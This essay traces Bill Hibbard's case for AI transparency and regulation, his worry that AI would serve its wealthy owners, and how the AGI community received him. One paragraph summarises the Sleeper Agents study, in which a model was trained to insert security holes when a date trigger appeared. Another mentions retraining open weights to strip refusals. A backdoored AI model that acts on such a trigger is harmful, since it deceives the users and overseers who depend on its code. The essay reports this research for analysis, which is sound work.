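From 2008 Hibbard relied mainly on transparency. He wanted developers to publish how advanced AI works and what it is for, and later their test results, so that people could find out whom a machine serves while they could still object. He still wanted regulation, but he came to doubt that regulators would resist the companies without the support of an informed public. In his 2014 book he added a mathematical design for a machine that gives everybody's wishes equal weight. He admitted that he had connected this design only weakly to the politics of getting anyone to use it.

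### Designers as humanity's agents

Hibbard presented *Open Source AI* in March 2008 at a workshop that followed the first AGI conference. His own list also includes a talk there called *AI Politics*. That talk was probably his presentation of the paper, since the workshop programme has only *Open Source AI* under his name and the paper has a section headed "AI Politics".

Hibbard started from the division of labour, in which voters leave lawmaking to legislators and shareholders leave business decisions to executives. People who act for others may serve themselves instead, and the usual safeguard is to let those they represent see what they are doing. Hibbard argued that AI designers, and the officials and executives who pay for their computers, represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not", because what they build will affect everyone. A company's directors have legal duties to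 the company and its shareholders, but generally none to a stranger who loses a job to its machine. Hibbard wanted the law and public opinion to recognise a wider duty to everyone affected. Open-source design would follow from that duty, since the public cannot check on agents who work in secret.

Someone who dislikes a published AI design can't vote it out the way shareholders can vote out a director, so openness needed regulation to back it up. In Hibbard's scheme, the public would learn from the designs, a broad movement would press the government, and the government would act on advice from scientists. His 2003 plan had relied on officials to inspect designs. If the designs were public, anyone could also check the officials' work.

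He also hoped that openness would make the politics of AI less hostile, based on his experience with software. The mailing lists for his open-source graphics programs had "occasional foolishness but never any flame wars", while users of a proprietary system in his department mistrusted one another. He called this evidence anecdotal, though it had changed his political attitudes in general. It is weak evidence about superintelligence, because scientists sharing a free weather program have very little to fight over.

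### What outsiders could find in an open design

Hibbard's other reason for publishing designs was to find mistakes. Yudkowsky hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly. In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued that nobody could prove what an AI would achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he needed to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard sided with Legg, because an AI's intentions exist in physical hardware, so a proof about them is also a proof about the physical world. That rules out complete certainty, but a proof that assumes the hardware works can still be useful, and chip designers use such proofs. Hibbard's better argument was that mathematicians often make mistakes in proofs and find them by publishing.

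Publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will examine it. Heartbleed was a serious bug that a programmer accidentally added in 2012 to OpenSSL, a free program that much of the web used for encryption. Attackers could use it to read passwords from a server's memory. Although the code was public, two years passed before anyone reported the bug. One of the people who found it was a Google engineer outside the project, who could hardly have done so if the code had been secret.

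Hibbard paid particular attention to designs that serve their owners. In the machines he had in mind, the goal is a separate formula, so a reader could see whether it rewards profit or leaves some people out. A modern neural network has no such formula. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when they gave the year as 2024. The training examples would have revealed this behaviour, whereas a complete copy of the model would be billions of unlabelled numbers. For Hibbard's purpose, an account of how a company trained its model may now be more useful than a copy of the model.

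### Careless and hostile builders

An open design also helps people who would build something dangerous through malice or incompetence. Even if each builder is fairly careful, the risk grows with the number of builders. If 20 groups have the same design and each has a 5% chance of running it recklessly, the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

Hibbard raised this objection himself in 2008. He answered that competent people with good intentions would have to build AI first and use it to stop the others. He expected democracies to lead the way, and thought their governments' technological lead was large enough for them to win even with a public design. He rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, where secrecy had arguably helped humanity, partly because the owner of an AI can use it to prevent others from developing one. But a company or dictator that built AI first could use that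 advantage against a democracy. Companies also now own the largest AI computers, so a government would have to regulate or seize them before it had the lead Hibbard assumed.

Hibbard returned to the problem in March 2016 with Baladis, Goertzel, the robot maker David Hanson and other co-authors. *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* called for advanced AI to be transparent and open. Critics pointed to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay that the blogger Scott Alexander had published three months earlier. Alexander argued that publishing an AI's design would give it to a Dr. Good, who takes precautions, but also to a Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother, and a Dr. Evil.

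Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Dr. Evil would be easy to find. He thought only a few institutions could afford the computers for the first human-level AI, and that whoever built it would already be using them fairly efficiently, which left little room for a sudden leap. The machine would also have to learn by interacting with the world, where people would notice it. Governments could then shut the project down if the public was firmly against secret AI. Hibbard also noted that mammal brains differ in volume by a factor of 10,000, but the number of links separating their neurons stays at about 2.6, so each neuron in a larger brain needs more connections. He suspected that large AIs would have the same problem. This is weak evidence about computers, which do not have to copy the wiring of a brain.

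His better reply was to ask how anyone would know that Dr. Good is good. Secrecy protects the public from Dr. Evil only if the people keeping the secret deserve trust, and it also prevents the public from checking whether they do. Hibbard (2017) added to this argument in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, a response to principles that AI researchers had agreed on at a conference in Asilomar, California. He wrote that algorithms alone do not help bad actors much, because bad actors also need data about the world, and he thought they would expose themselves by gathering it. He expected people to object that transparency gives away a competitive advantage, and answered that the stakes for humanity matter more.

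These arguments work best when someone has only an algorithm and must still train the machine, but they fail when someone can download a finished model, because the developer has already paid for the computers and collected the data. Hibbard did not distinguish between these cases in 2008, and the petition asked for several kinds of openness at once.

### Releasing a model and disclosing its purpose

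Within days, Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, responded in a discussion Hibbard had opened, *Getting the word out about the petition* (Hibbard 2016). She agreed that it was very important to know what AI is used for and how it works, but thought open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous because laypeople could do harm with faulty code. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He judged that openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good in both the short and the long term, but that openness about source code and science could tighten the race between developers, leaving the leader less time for precautions.

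The argument today is mostly about open weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, retrain it and remove its refusals. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open models too, partly so that the rest of the world would not build on Chinese ones. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August. Before doing so, it retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that the result stayed below its own "High" level of risk. Such a test covers only the methods its testers thought of, and the developer can't take the weights back if someone later finds a more dangerous one.

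Open weights can solve part of Hibbard's problem. R1 avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre or gave the Chinese government's line. Because its weights were public, the American company Perplexity was able to retrain it within weeks to answer those questions and publish the new version. Users of that version had a capable AI that no longer served the Chinese government's political purpose.

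But the public cannot learn a developer's aims from the weights alone. DeepSeek described its training methods in a paper but did not release its training data. A company can also give away one model and keep secret the one its hundreds of millions of users talk to, which is the kind Hibbard feared most.

A developer can also disclose its purposes and methods without releasing the system itself. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans but lets them keep their model weights private. In June 2025 Hibbard added to his web list that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had publicly supported AI transparency. Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so Hibbard apparently welcomed disclosure even when a developer kept its weights private.

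A weakness of disclosure is that companies can lie. In 2016 Hibbard gave the example of Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to conceal software that cut emissions during official tests but let them rise on the road. He wanted similar outrage about secret AI projects. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, without seeing the code. This suggests that the public needs independent tests of the AI that people actually use, as well as a statement of its purpose.

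### A machine for the most powerful 1%

In their 2012 dialogue, Muehlhauser and Hibbard started from six statements they both accepted, including that AGI was likely this century and that making it good for humanity would take careful effort. Another was changed at Hibbard's request to say that AGI "poses existential and other serious risks". Among the "other" risks was the one that worried him most, that an AI would learn the values of its rich and powerful owners very well and dominate everyone else for their benefit. A commenter on the dialogue called such an AI a "1% machine". Hibbard was less worried that an AI would kill everyone because it could not learn human values.

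Hibbard thought the political problem was harder than the technical one. He compared it to finance, where people largely know how to keep an economy stable by limiting debt and enforcing honest accounts, but imposing those limits is politically difficult. Muehlhauser was not sure which was harder. He was very worried about machines that served a narrow group, but "just as worried" about well-meaning builders who did not take unintended consequences seriously.

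Hibbard was relatively calm about extinction because he thought every reasonable person would give it the lowest possible score, so an AI that combined people's values would avoid it. Muehlhauser answered that many people believe in fates worse than death, and that the philosopher David Benatar thinks it is better never to have been born. He added that programmers would have to define "human" for the machine, and compared making the first superintelligence pursue human values to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a solution and attributed their disagreement to different intuitions. Muehlhauser's argument was stronger here, because Hibbard assumed an AI that already combined people's values, and Muehlhauser doubted that anyone knew how to build one.

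Hibbard told Muehlhauser that politics would be necessary whichever danger took priority. Slowing research worldwide would take a huge political effort, and so would making everyone use a safe design once one was found. Muehlhauser suggested slowing research by persuading a few leading researchers to stop, as Joseph Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. He also suggested that governments could treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he saw that this might start an arms race. Hibbard thought nobody could slow research, because businesses, armies, politicians and medical researchers all had strong reasons to want more capable AI. He preferred to put the effort into safety research and a political movement, which could build on existing anger about privacy and lost jobs. Muehlhauser doubted that an educated public would make wise decisions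 about something so complicated, but added that experts might do no better.

Another commenter argued that the owners of a 1% machine would care about other people at least a little. If they spent 0.001% of the machine's resources on everyone else, the result would be 100,000 times worse than a fair machine, a difference the commenter considered negligible next to extinction. In an economy a billion times larger than today's, that share would still be 10,000 times today's entire economy. Everyone could be rich, but only the owners would have any say, much as in the "bread and circuses" future that Hibbard thought most likely. He and the commenter could agree on all the numbers and still disagree about how much that loss of control matters.

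Hibbard also noted that counting everyone's wishes would include those of groups that want other groups dead or subjugated. He suggested "semantic surgery" to remove such wishes from the values the machine received, without changing the people who held them. Somebody would have to decide which wishes to remove. A government might classify a minority's desire for independence as hatred of the majority, and the surgery would then remove the wishes of people it was supposed to protect.

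### Whose wishes count in the 2014 book

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard imagines a company called Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion to talk to. The company's central computer learns from these conversations a model of society too complicated for any human to understand. The chief executive cannot give the computer detailed orders about things he does not understand, so he simply tells it to maximise profits. The public loses control to the company at about the same time as the company loses control to the computer.

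Hibbard's alternative was the design from his prize-winning paper, in which a machine models every living person and has each simulated person score possible futures between 0 and 1. In the book he defended this on political grounds, arguing that a machine that cannot combine different people's values can serve only one person, who would become a dictator. He compared the limits on scores to "one person, one vote", since nobody can add more than 1 or less than 0 to the total.

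The comparison is not exact, as a small example shows:

| Person | Score for future A | Score for future B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chloe | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Two of the three prefer B, but the machine chooses A. That may be right if Ana's life depends on the choice, but it is unfair if she simply likes giving extreme scores. Hibbard's extra weight for low scores would not change the result. Parents or guardians would score on behalf of young children, so a mother of three might submit four sets of scores.

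The book also shows how little an owner would have to change to make the machine serve private interests. Instead of counting everyone equally, it would calculate

*U* = the sum over all listed people of *c* × *s*

where *s* is a person's score and *c* is that person's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The weights might follow share ownership. Suppose the founder owns 60% of the company. A plan that the founder scores at 1 and every other shareholder at 0 has a total of 0.6. A plan that everyone scores at 0.5 has a total of 0.5, so the machine picks the founder's plan. Workers and customers who own no shares are not on the list at all.

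Hibbard warned that giving people unequal weights in an AI's decisions would create extreme inequality. Yet in 2015 he suggested that the people who develop AI might receive heavier weights as a reward. Money would be a safer reward, because a government can tax a fortune later, while a heavier weight gives its holder a lasting advantage in every decision the AI makes.

Treating everyone equally would also reduce privacy, because the machine would need enough information about people to predict how they would score any conceivable future. Hibbard called this extremely intrusive and said it went against his own "somewhat libertarian" instincts. But he thought companies and governments would soon be watching people this closely anyway, and that it was better to do it for everyone's benefit. He offered two ways to opt out. People could refuse to talk to the machine but still let it observe them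 and count their wishes. Or they could refuse observation as well, but then, unlike voters in a secret ballot, they would lose their say by keeping their privacy. The machine would leave out their wishes, and only other people's compassion would protect them.

Hibbard considered letting each group have its own AI instead of one shared AI, with a rule against any action that lowered someone else's score too far. But he expected those AIs to compete and thought the rule would be hard to enforce. One shared machine would have absolute power and would tempt whoever ran it. Several machines might negotiate a common goal, as countries negotiate treaties, or they might fight, with unpredictable results. He called the choice "a real dilemma" and did not resolve it.

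### What the public would learn from the tests

In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), Hibbard proposed testing AI designs in a simulated world, and he intended the simulations mainly for the people building the AI. In his 2014 book, he added that developers should make the results public so that people could form an opinion about AI policy.

Both versions could calculate statistics about people's wealth, health and intelligence in the simulated future. If the results were published, voters might learn that a planned machine would leave nearly all the wealth with its owners, and could demand that the government refuse permission for it. This was the closest Hibbard came to making his mathematics useful for his political goals.

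The plan would still need a regulator to make companies report every simulation they run. Each simulation involves chance, so a company could otherwise run a hundred and publish only the most attractive one. The public also could not see everything, because the simulated world would contain a detailed model of every living person, so people would have to rely on summaries and those who wrote them.

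### Did the mathematics replace the politics?

It took over most of his formal papers for several years, but his view of the main danger did not change. In his 2011 talk on equality, Hibbard still warned that superior intelligence would combine with the wealth and power of a few. He opened the political chapter of his 2014 book by predicting that researchers would solve the technical problems and saying that the greatest risks were political. That chapter takes up about ten of the book's roughly 140 pages.

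When Muehlhauser interviewed him in March 2015, Hibbard still expected regulation. He said that Americans need a licence to own explosives, so it would be absurd to let anyone develop superintelligence without rules. But he had become more pessimistic about writing those rules. Congress had regulated banking with a 37-page law in 1933 but needed 848 pages in 2010, and he blamed the increase on lobbying by the people the law affected. He expected AI companies to have many lawyers too, and to use the regulated systems themselves to find loopholes. Hibbard, who had once drafted a law in two sentences, now pointed out that the Supreme Court was hearing a case about the meaning of four words in a health-care law.

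He thought an educated public was the best defence, as it had been with car safety. The following year he argued that transparency would also help prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it. Many voters can understand that a chatbot's owner is using it to persuade them to support a candidate, even though few will read 848 pages of law.

Hibbard expected a language barrier between ordinary people and the most intelligent minds, and thought it might end democracy in practice. If large AI systems took account of each person's values, he said in the interview, that "may take the place of direct democracy". He offered this as a possibility and did not recommend abolishing elections. Still, the idea is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2003 about the consent of the governed. Voters can remove a government without giving a reason, but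 a woman whose simulated self scored the future at 0.2 has no way to remove the machine and may never learn that her simulated self was consulted.

Hibbard admitted in the same interview that the connection between his technical chapters and the political one was "weak", and explained that political issues are "just difficult". The technical chapters describe what a fair machine would calculate but give companies no reason to build one.

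He spent much of the next decade campaigning, answering a White House request for advice on AI in 2016 and writing repeatedly to the *New York Times*. In *We Need AI Transparency* (Hibbard, 2019), an op-ed he sent to the *Times*, which did not publish it, he warned that billions of connected devices would give whoever controlled the servers behind them the power to watch and manage society. He thought China had already passed the point of no return on the way to "total thought control". That judgment was premature, since people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions in November 2022, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, both the *Times* and the *Guardian* turned down another article calling for AI on the internet to be transparent.

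## How common were such political concerns in early AGI writing?

Several writers worried about who would control advanced AI, and at least one did so before Hibbard. There is much less evidence that most people in the early AGI community shared this concern, and the concern had little visible effect on their research before 2015.

One dated text is enough to show that somebody made the argument. Showing that most of the community accepted it would take a poll or a systematic count of what people wrote, and nobody seems to have done either while Hibbard was arguing with the Institute. To show that the argument shaped research, a historian would have to find projects, grants or prizes that would have gone differently without it.

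### Who else asked who would control AI?

Such concerns are as old as the term AGI, which the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced in 1997 in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), cites Gubrud among those who warned that AGI could help a group plan military operations or a political takeover. Gubrud was mainly concerned with rivalry between states, while Hibbard was concerned with relations between the owners of AI and everyone else.

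Nick Bostrom came closer to Hibbard in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he warned that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve a select group instead of humanity, but he did not use this to argue for regulation. When Hibbard reviewed the speakers for the 2006 Singularity Summit, he knew of nothing Bostrom had written in favour of regulating intelligent machines, although Bostrom had discussed regulating biotechnology and nanotechnology.

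Other people also wanted controls on AI. In his May 2003 challenge to Hibbard, Yudkowsky mentioned earlier conversations with supporters of AI regulation. A contributor to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, had gone further by 2002. In the thread *Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*, this person wanted somebody to track hardware purchases and competent AI researchers. Hibbard later proposed similar methods, but the contributor was trying to stop a loner from causing a catastrophe and did not mention companies using AI to rule.

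James Hughes was Hibbard's closest ally, and most of the views in his talk to the second Singularity Summit, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes 2007), were close to Hibbard's. The talk was about licensing dangerous machine minds, but Hughes also called for a "social wage" funded by what robots produce, so that people who lost their jobs would share in the wealth. He said that superintelligent human beings would need to be friendly too, and that people with vast power should be accountable.

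Hibbard and Hughes disagreed about what machines are owed. Hibbard wanted machines to have no interests of their own. Hughes thought a machine mind that could understand and obey the obligations of a democracy should be able to own property and vote. He doubted that it was right to make a mind always put human interests before its own, and compared this to forcing racists to undergo re-education. Hughes's position is kinder to machines, but unlike Hibbard's, it could let a company create new voters by copying a machine that had the right to vote.

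Ben Goertzel worried about corporations for a different reason, arguing in *Will Corporations Prevent the Singularity?* (2012) that companies have the clear goal of making money and would resist a singularity that threatened to make money obsolete. Hibbard answered the same month with *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money*. He had always expected companies to build the machines and profit from them. The two agreed about openness, but Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt recommended open-source development as an alternative to regulation, whereas Hibbard wanted both. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Goertzel and Pitt thought governments would not regulate AGI without an "AGI Sputnik", a technical achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone. They feared that by then researchers might build human-level AGI before diplomats could finish a treaty.

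The first AGI conference, AGI-08, gives a rough idea of how common political concerns were. The page for its *Workshop on the Sociocultural, Ethical and Futurological Implications of Artificial General Intelligence* lists ten contributions. Going by their titles, only two were mainly about political conflict: Hibbard's *Open Source AI* and a paper by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. The others covered subjects such as ethical development in machines, consciousness and a software framework for building AGI.

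Even de Garis was concerned with a different conflict. His title, listed in full in the computer science bibliography dblp, sets "Cosmists" against "Terrans" in a dispute over whether humanity should build godlike machines at all, which he expected to end in war. Hibbard expected nearly everyone to want the machines and the conflict to be over whom they served. J. Storrs Hall, another speaker, trusted markets and wanted people and machines to deal with each other under common rules of property and reciprocity. Those rules would protect people who own something, but Hibbard was worried about those who would have nothing left to sell.

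In the best-known paper from that workshop, *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro argues that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, whoever built it. Sotala and Yampolskiy use the paper to explain why AGI could be dangerous. They mention *Open Source AI* only when they discuss remedies.

### Two rejections and a prize

Hibbard had some reason to think that organisers avoided his subject. The 2005 AAAI symposium on machine ethics rejected his paper, and he knew of another rejected paper, by "a well-known writer on AI ethics", on the practical problems that intelligent machines would cause. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he wrote that the one published paper to discuss such problems, by Selmer Bringsjord, did so only to rebut Bill Joy's warnings. Bringsjord doubted that intelligent machines were possible.

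But the symposium is weak evidence about the AGI community, because it belonged to the machine ethics community. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the two groups as working separately on how machines should make moral decisions. The AGI group studied advanced AGI, while the machine ethics group usually studied current systems and their immediate uses. Machine ethics reviewers could have rejected a paper on superintelligence without having any view on who should control it.

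The AGI-09 rejection is more relevant, since the same community had accepted *Open Source AI* a year earlier. The organisers of AGI-09's *The Future of AI* workshop welcomed social questions. In their call for papers, they asked whether robots would put everyone out of work, whether the robots should then support people in "idle luxury", and whether wiser machines ought to be in charge. They advertised a talk by James Albus on how people would get an income if AGI did all the jobs. They also asked how to correct the view of AI that the public got from films about killer robots, and Hibbard's rejected paper, *Temptation*, was partly about that.

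The organisers nevertheless treated "robots" and "humans" as the two sides in their questions. They asked whether robots would seize power, but not whether the robots' owners would, which was Hibbard's question. This could explain the rejection, but so could the paper itself, which was one page long, the minimum the organisers allowed for abstracts, and ended with ideas for films. Goertzel spoke at the workshop about sousveillance, in which ordinary people watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them, so the reviewers were probably not hostile to every argument about power.

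Hibbard also spoke about equality at a workshop of the 2011 AGI conference, so the AGI workshops accepted two of the three political pieces he is known to have offered them. That is a better record than his complaints suggest, though the main conferences gave far more room to his mathematics. He presented a technical paper at the main AGI-09 conference, in the same week as the workshop that had rejected *Temptation*, and sat on a panel with Marcus Hutter.

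Hibbard's complaint about the 2006 Summit looks different given that Hughes, whom he had recommended, spoke there the next year. In his reply to Hibbard, Hughes had suggested another speaker, the law professor Gary Marchant, who had written about the regulation of genetics and nanotechnology. Hughes had also argued that supporting moderate rules was good tactics because they would reduce the pressure for a complete ban. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported that the Singularity Institute convened the 2007 meeting and that about 600 people came. Whether or not Hibbard's complaint led to the invitation, the Institute gave Hughes an hour or less on its best platform. He used it to criticise the Institute's supporters, mocking the hope that "three guys in their shorts in some AI computer lab" would solve all the world's problems.

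The Institute was more interested in Hibbard's mathematics. In a 2012 dialogue with Hibbard, Muehlhauser praised him as one of relatively few people working on how to give an AI human values, and named *Model-based Utility Functions* as an example. Hibbard asked the Institute to address political risks as well as technical ones. Muehlhauser shared the concern but said his biggest problem was a shortage of good researchers on AGI safety. The two then went back to discussing utility functions.

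Hibbard received the prize and the research associateship that December. In 2014 he and Muehlhauser published an article, *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, in the main magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The old quarrel had not made him an outcast, but this doesn't show that the Institute now agreed with his politics, because the winning paper was about designing a safe agent.

### How later writers used his work

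Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey is useful for comparing how Hibbard's politics and his technical work were received. Sotala was at MIRI, and the two reviewed proposals from several hundred sources. They cite eight texts by Hibbard, from the 2001 column to four pieces published in 2012.

"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, acknowledges early on that AGI might give "overwhelming military, economic, or political power" to whoever controls it, then sets this aside to concentrate on machines that do harm even though their owners mean well. On regulation, it says that Hibbard calls for international rules to make AGIs value people's long-term well-being, "but does not go into much detail". It mentions his open-source proposal in one sentence. It gives a fuller account of his 2001 design for a machine that values human happiness and his 2012 retraction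 of it, and also describes his ideas for testing an AI in simulation and having it learn people's values.

The complaint about detail is fair for the 2005 paper they cite. But Hibbard's draft rule of May 2003, which he posted to a mailing list and they do not cite, was much more detailed. They thought the most detailed regulation proposal to date was possibly Grant Wilson's. He wanted a treaty under which experts would decide whether a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern", and states would then have to regulate or temporarily prohibit it. Wilson's treaty has better procedures than Hibbard's rule, but the rule is more specific about which machines to regulate and how to find them.

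Sotala and Yampolskiy were "generally supportive of regulation" and counted it among the most promising medium-term approaches, so regulation was no longer a fringe idea among AGI safety researchers by 2014. But they supported it mainly to avoid an arms race in which developers cut corners on safety. Hibbard, by contrast, wanted to stop even a careful, competent company from building a machine that did exactly what its owners wanted.

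Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which came out too late for the survey to cover, brought questions of control to a much larger audience. Bostrom argued that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought developers should commit to this early, while nobody knew who would win, because a group that does not expect to come first loses little by promising to share. He also considered international collaboration and whether a government might take over a leading project. Hibbard shared the aim but would not have relied on developers' promises. One of Bostrom's examples of a goal gone wrong is a machine that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Yudkowsky had made much the same objection to Hibbard's 2001 design.

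Yudkowsky probably did more than anyone else to make Hibbard known in AI safety, by using him as an example of a mistake that, as Yudkowsky told him in 2006, plenty of other AI researchers had made. Yudkowsky's chapter describes Hibbard's wish for machines to love human smiles but does not mention his fear of corporate rule.

Researchers have continued to develop some of Hibbard's technical ideas. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter examined his answer to wireheading in 2016. In 2021 the mathematician Samuel Alexander published a paper on a measure of intelligence that Hibbard had proposed ten years earlier. The measure uses a guessing game in which a predictor tries to anticipate an opponent's next move, and it rates the predictor by how much computing time its opponents can use and still lose. Alexander invited Hibbard to be a co-author, so the paper is not wholly independent evidence of interest.

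It is harder to show that his politics influenced the recent work on power concentration. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups shares his point about soldiers, but that is weak evidence of influence. Political scientists had long made similar points about dictators, and a writer could apply them to robot soldiers without having heard of Hibbard.

Fear of powerful owners later shaped an AI laboratory. In 2017, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk during a dispute about control of the company. He said OpenAI's purpose included avoiding an "AGI dictatorship". He reminded Musk that Musk himself feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one, and warned that the structure Musk wanted could let Musk become a dictator too. The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They show powerful people taking the danger Hibbard described seriously, though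 they responded by building a rival AI and arguing over who should run it.

### Did most members of SL4 oppose regulation?

Hibbard wrote on 26 May 2003 that "most members" of SL4 wanted to allow AI without regulation. He was arguing with them at the time, and he did not say what he based this on.

Some of the surviving messages support him. Yudkowsky opposed regulation, and Atkins rejected the idea that the public should have authority over AI. Hibbard answered six objections to regulation in general and three to his own version of it, which suggests he had met considerable resistance. But the evidence from other participants is less clear. Goertzel thought regulation might matter if machines improved slowly. Durant Schoon defended the Institute on a separate question, and by 2008 Stuart was at least considering legislation.

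People who post in an argument are also a poor sample of those who read it. If 20 of 300 subscribers had posted and 15 of them had opposed regulation, the opponents would have been three-quarters of the posters but only 5% of the list. Hibbard was probably right that opposition dominated the discussion. His claim about most members may also be true, but the messages are not enough evidence for it.

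Readers of the 2012 dialogue still disagreed. One agreed that a machine serving the most powerful 1% was much more likely than an accident that destroyed civilisation. Another thought nobody would build such a machine, because a project that promised to serve all of humanity would find it easier to attract money and supporters. OpenAI did attract supporters with such a promise, but it did not attract enough money.

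### Why did his politics have so little influence?

People who expected a very fast takeoff thought there would be no time to pass a law, which partly explains the lack of support for Hibbard. But many who expected a slower takeoff did not support him either. Robin Hanson, for example, disputed Yudkowsky's prediction of a fast takeoff, yet he wanted laws that would make machines respect property and cared much less about the machines' values.

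Many of them disliked government. Hughes began his 2007 talk by saying that his background was in politics and public policy, and added, "Apparently some of you hate that, I've just heard." Peter Thiel, a libertarian investor, was one of the Institute's largest donors. But the community was not uniformly libertarian, at least in later years. In a 2011 survey of about 1,100 readers of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded, Scott Alexander found that 32% called themselves libertarian, 34% liberal and 27% socialist. Libertarians also had good reason to fear a government that had the only superintelligence, so their politics better explains why they rejected Hibbard's remedy than why they paid so little attention to the danger.

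The flaws in Hibbard's proposals also don't fully explain why his political concerns got little attention. Yudkowsky dismissed a law that rewarded machines for smiling faces, but this didn't address who would own the machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that Yudkowsky's own Collective Volition was vague too, yet people kept discussing it for years.

Hibbard's position outside the Institute was not decisive either. Hughes was also an outsider, but he got a place at the Summit. Even after Hibbard became a research associate, MIRI continued to work mostly on mathematics for years. Joining earlier might have won him more readers, but there is little sign that it would have changed the Institute's priorities.

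It probably mattered more that researchers could work with his mathematics. Hibbard told Muehlhauser that the AGI conferences and their journal were giving the mathematical theory "respectable publication venues", and he hoped this would attract young researchers. A student who read his paper on delusion boxes could look for a flaw in the argument or extend it to another kind of agent, then publish the result, but to act on his call for a mass movement, the student would have had to start one. By Hibbard's own list, the *New York Times* printed ten of his letters between 2004 and 2017, including one in 2008 headed "Superintelligent machines - partner or master?" Any of them could have reached far more people than a workshop paper, but he admitted in 2012 that he had "not been very effective in reaching the broader culture".

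Hibbard also gave his supporters very little to campaign for, because he wanted regulation to wait for a breakthrough that he thought was decades away. Most academics thought AGI was remote too, so politicians who took his advice had no reason to act yet.
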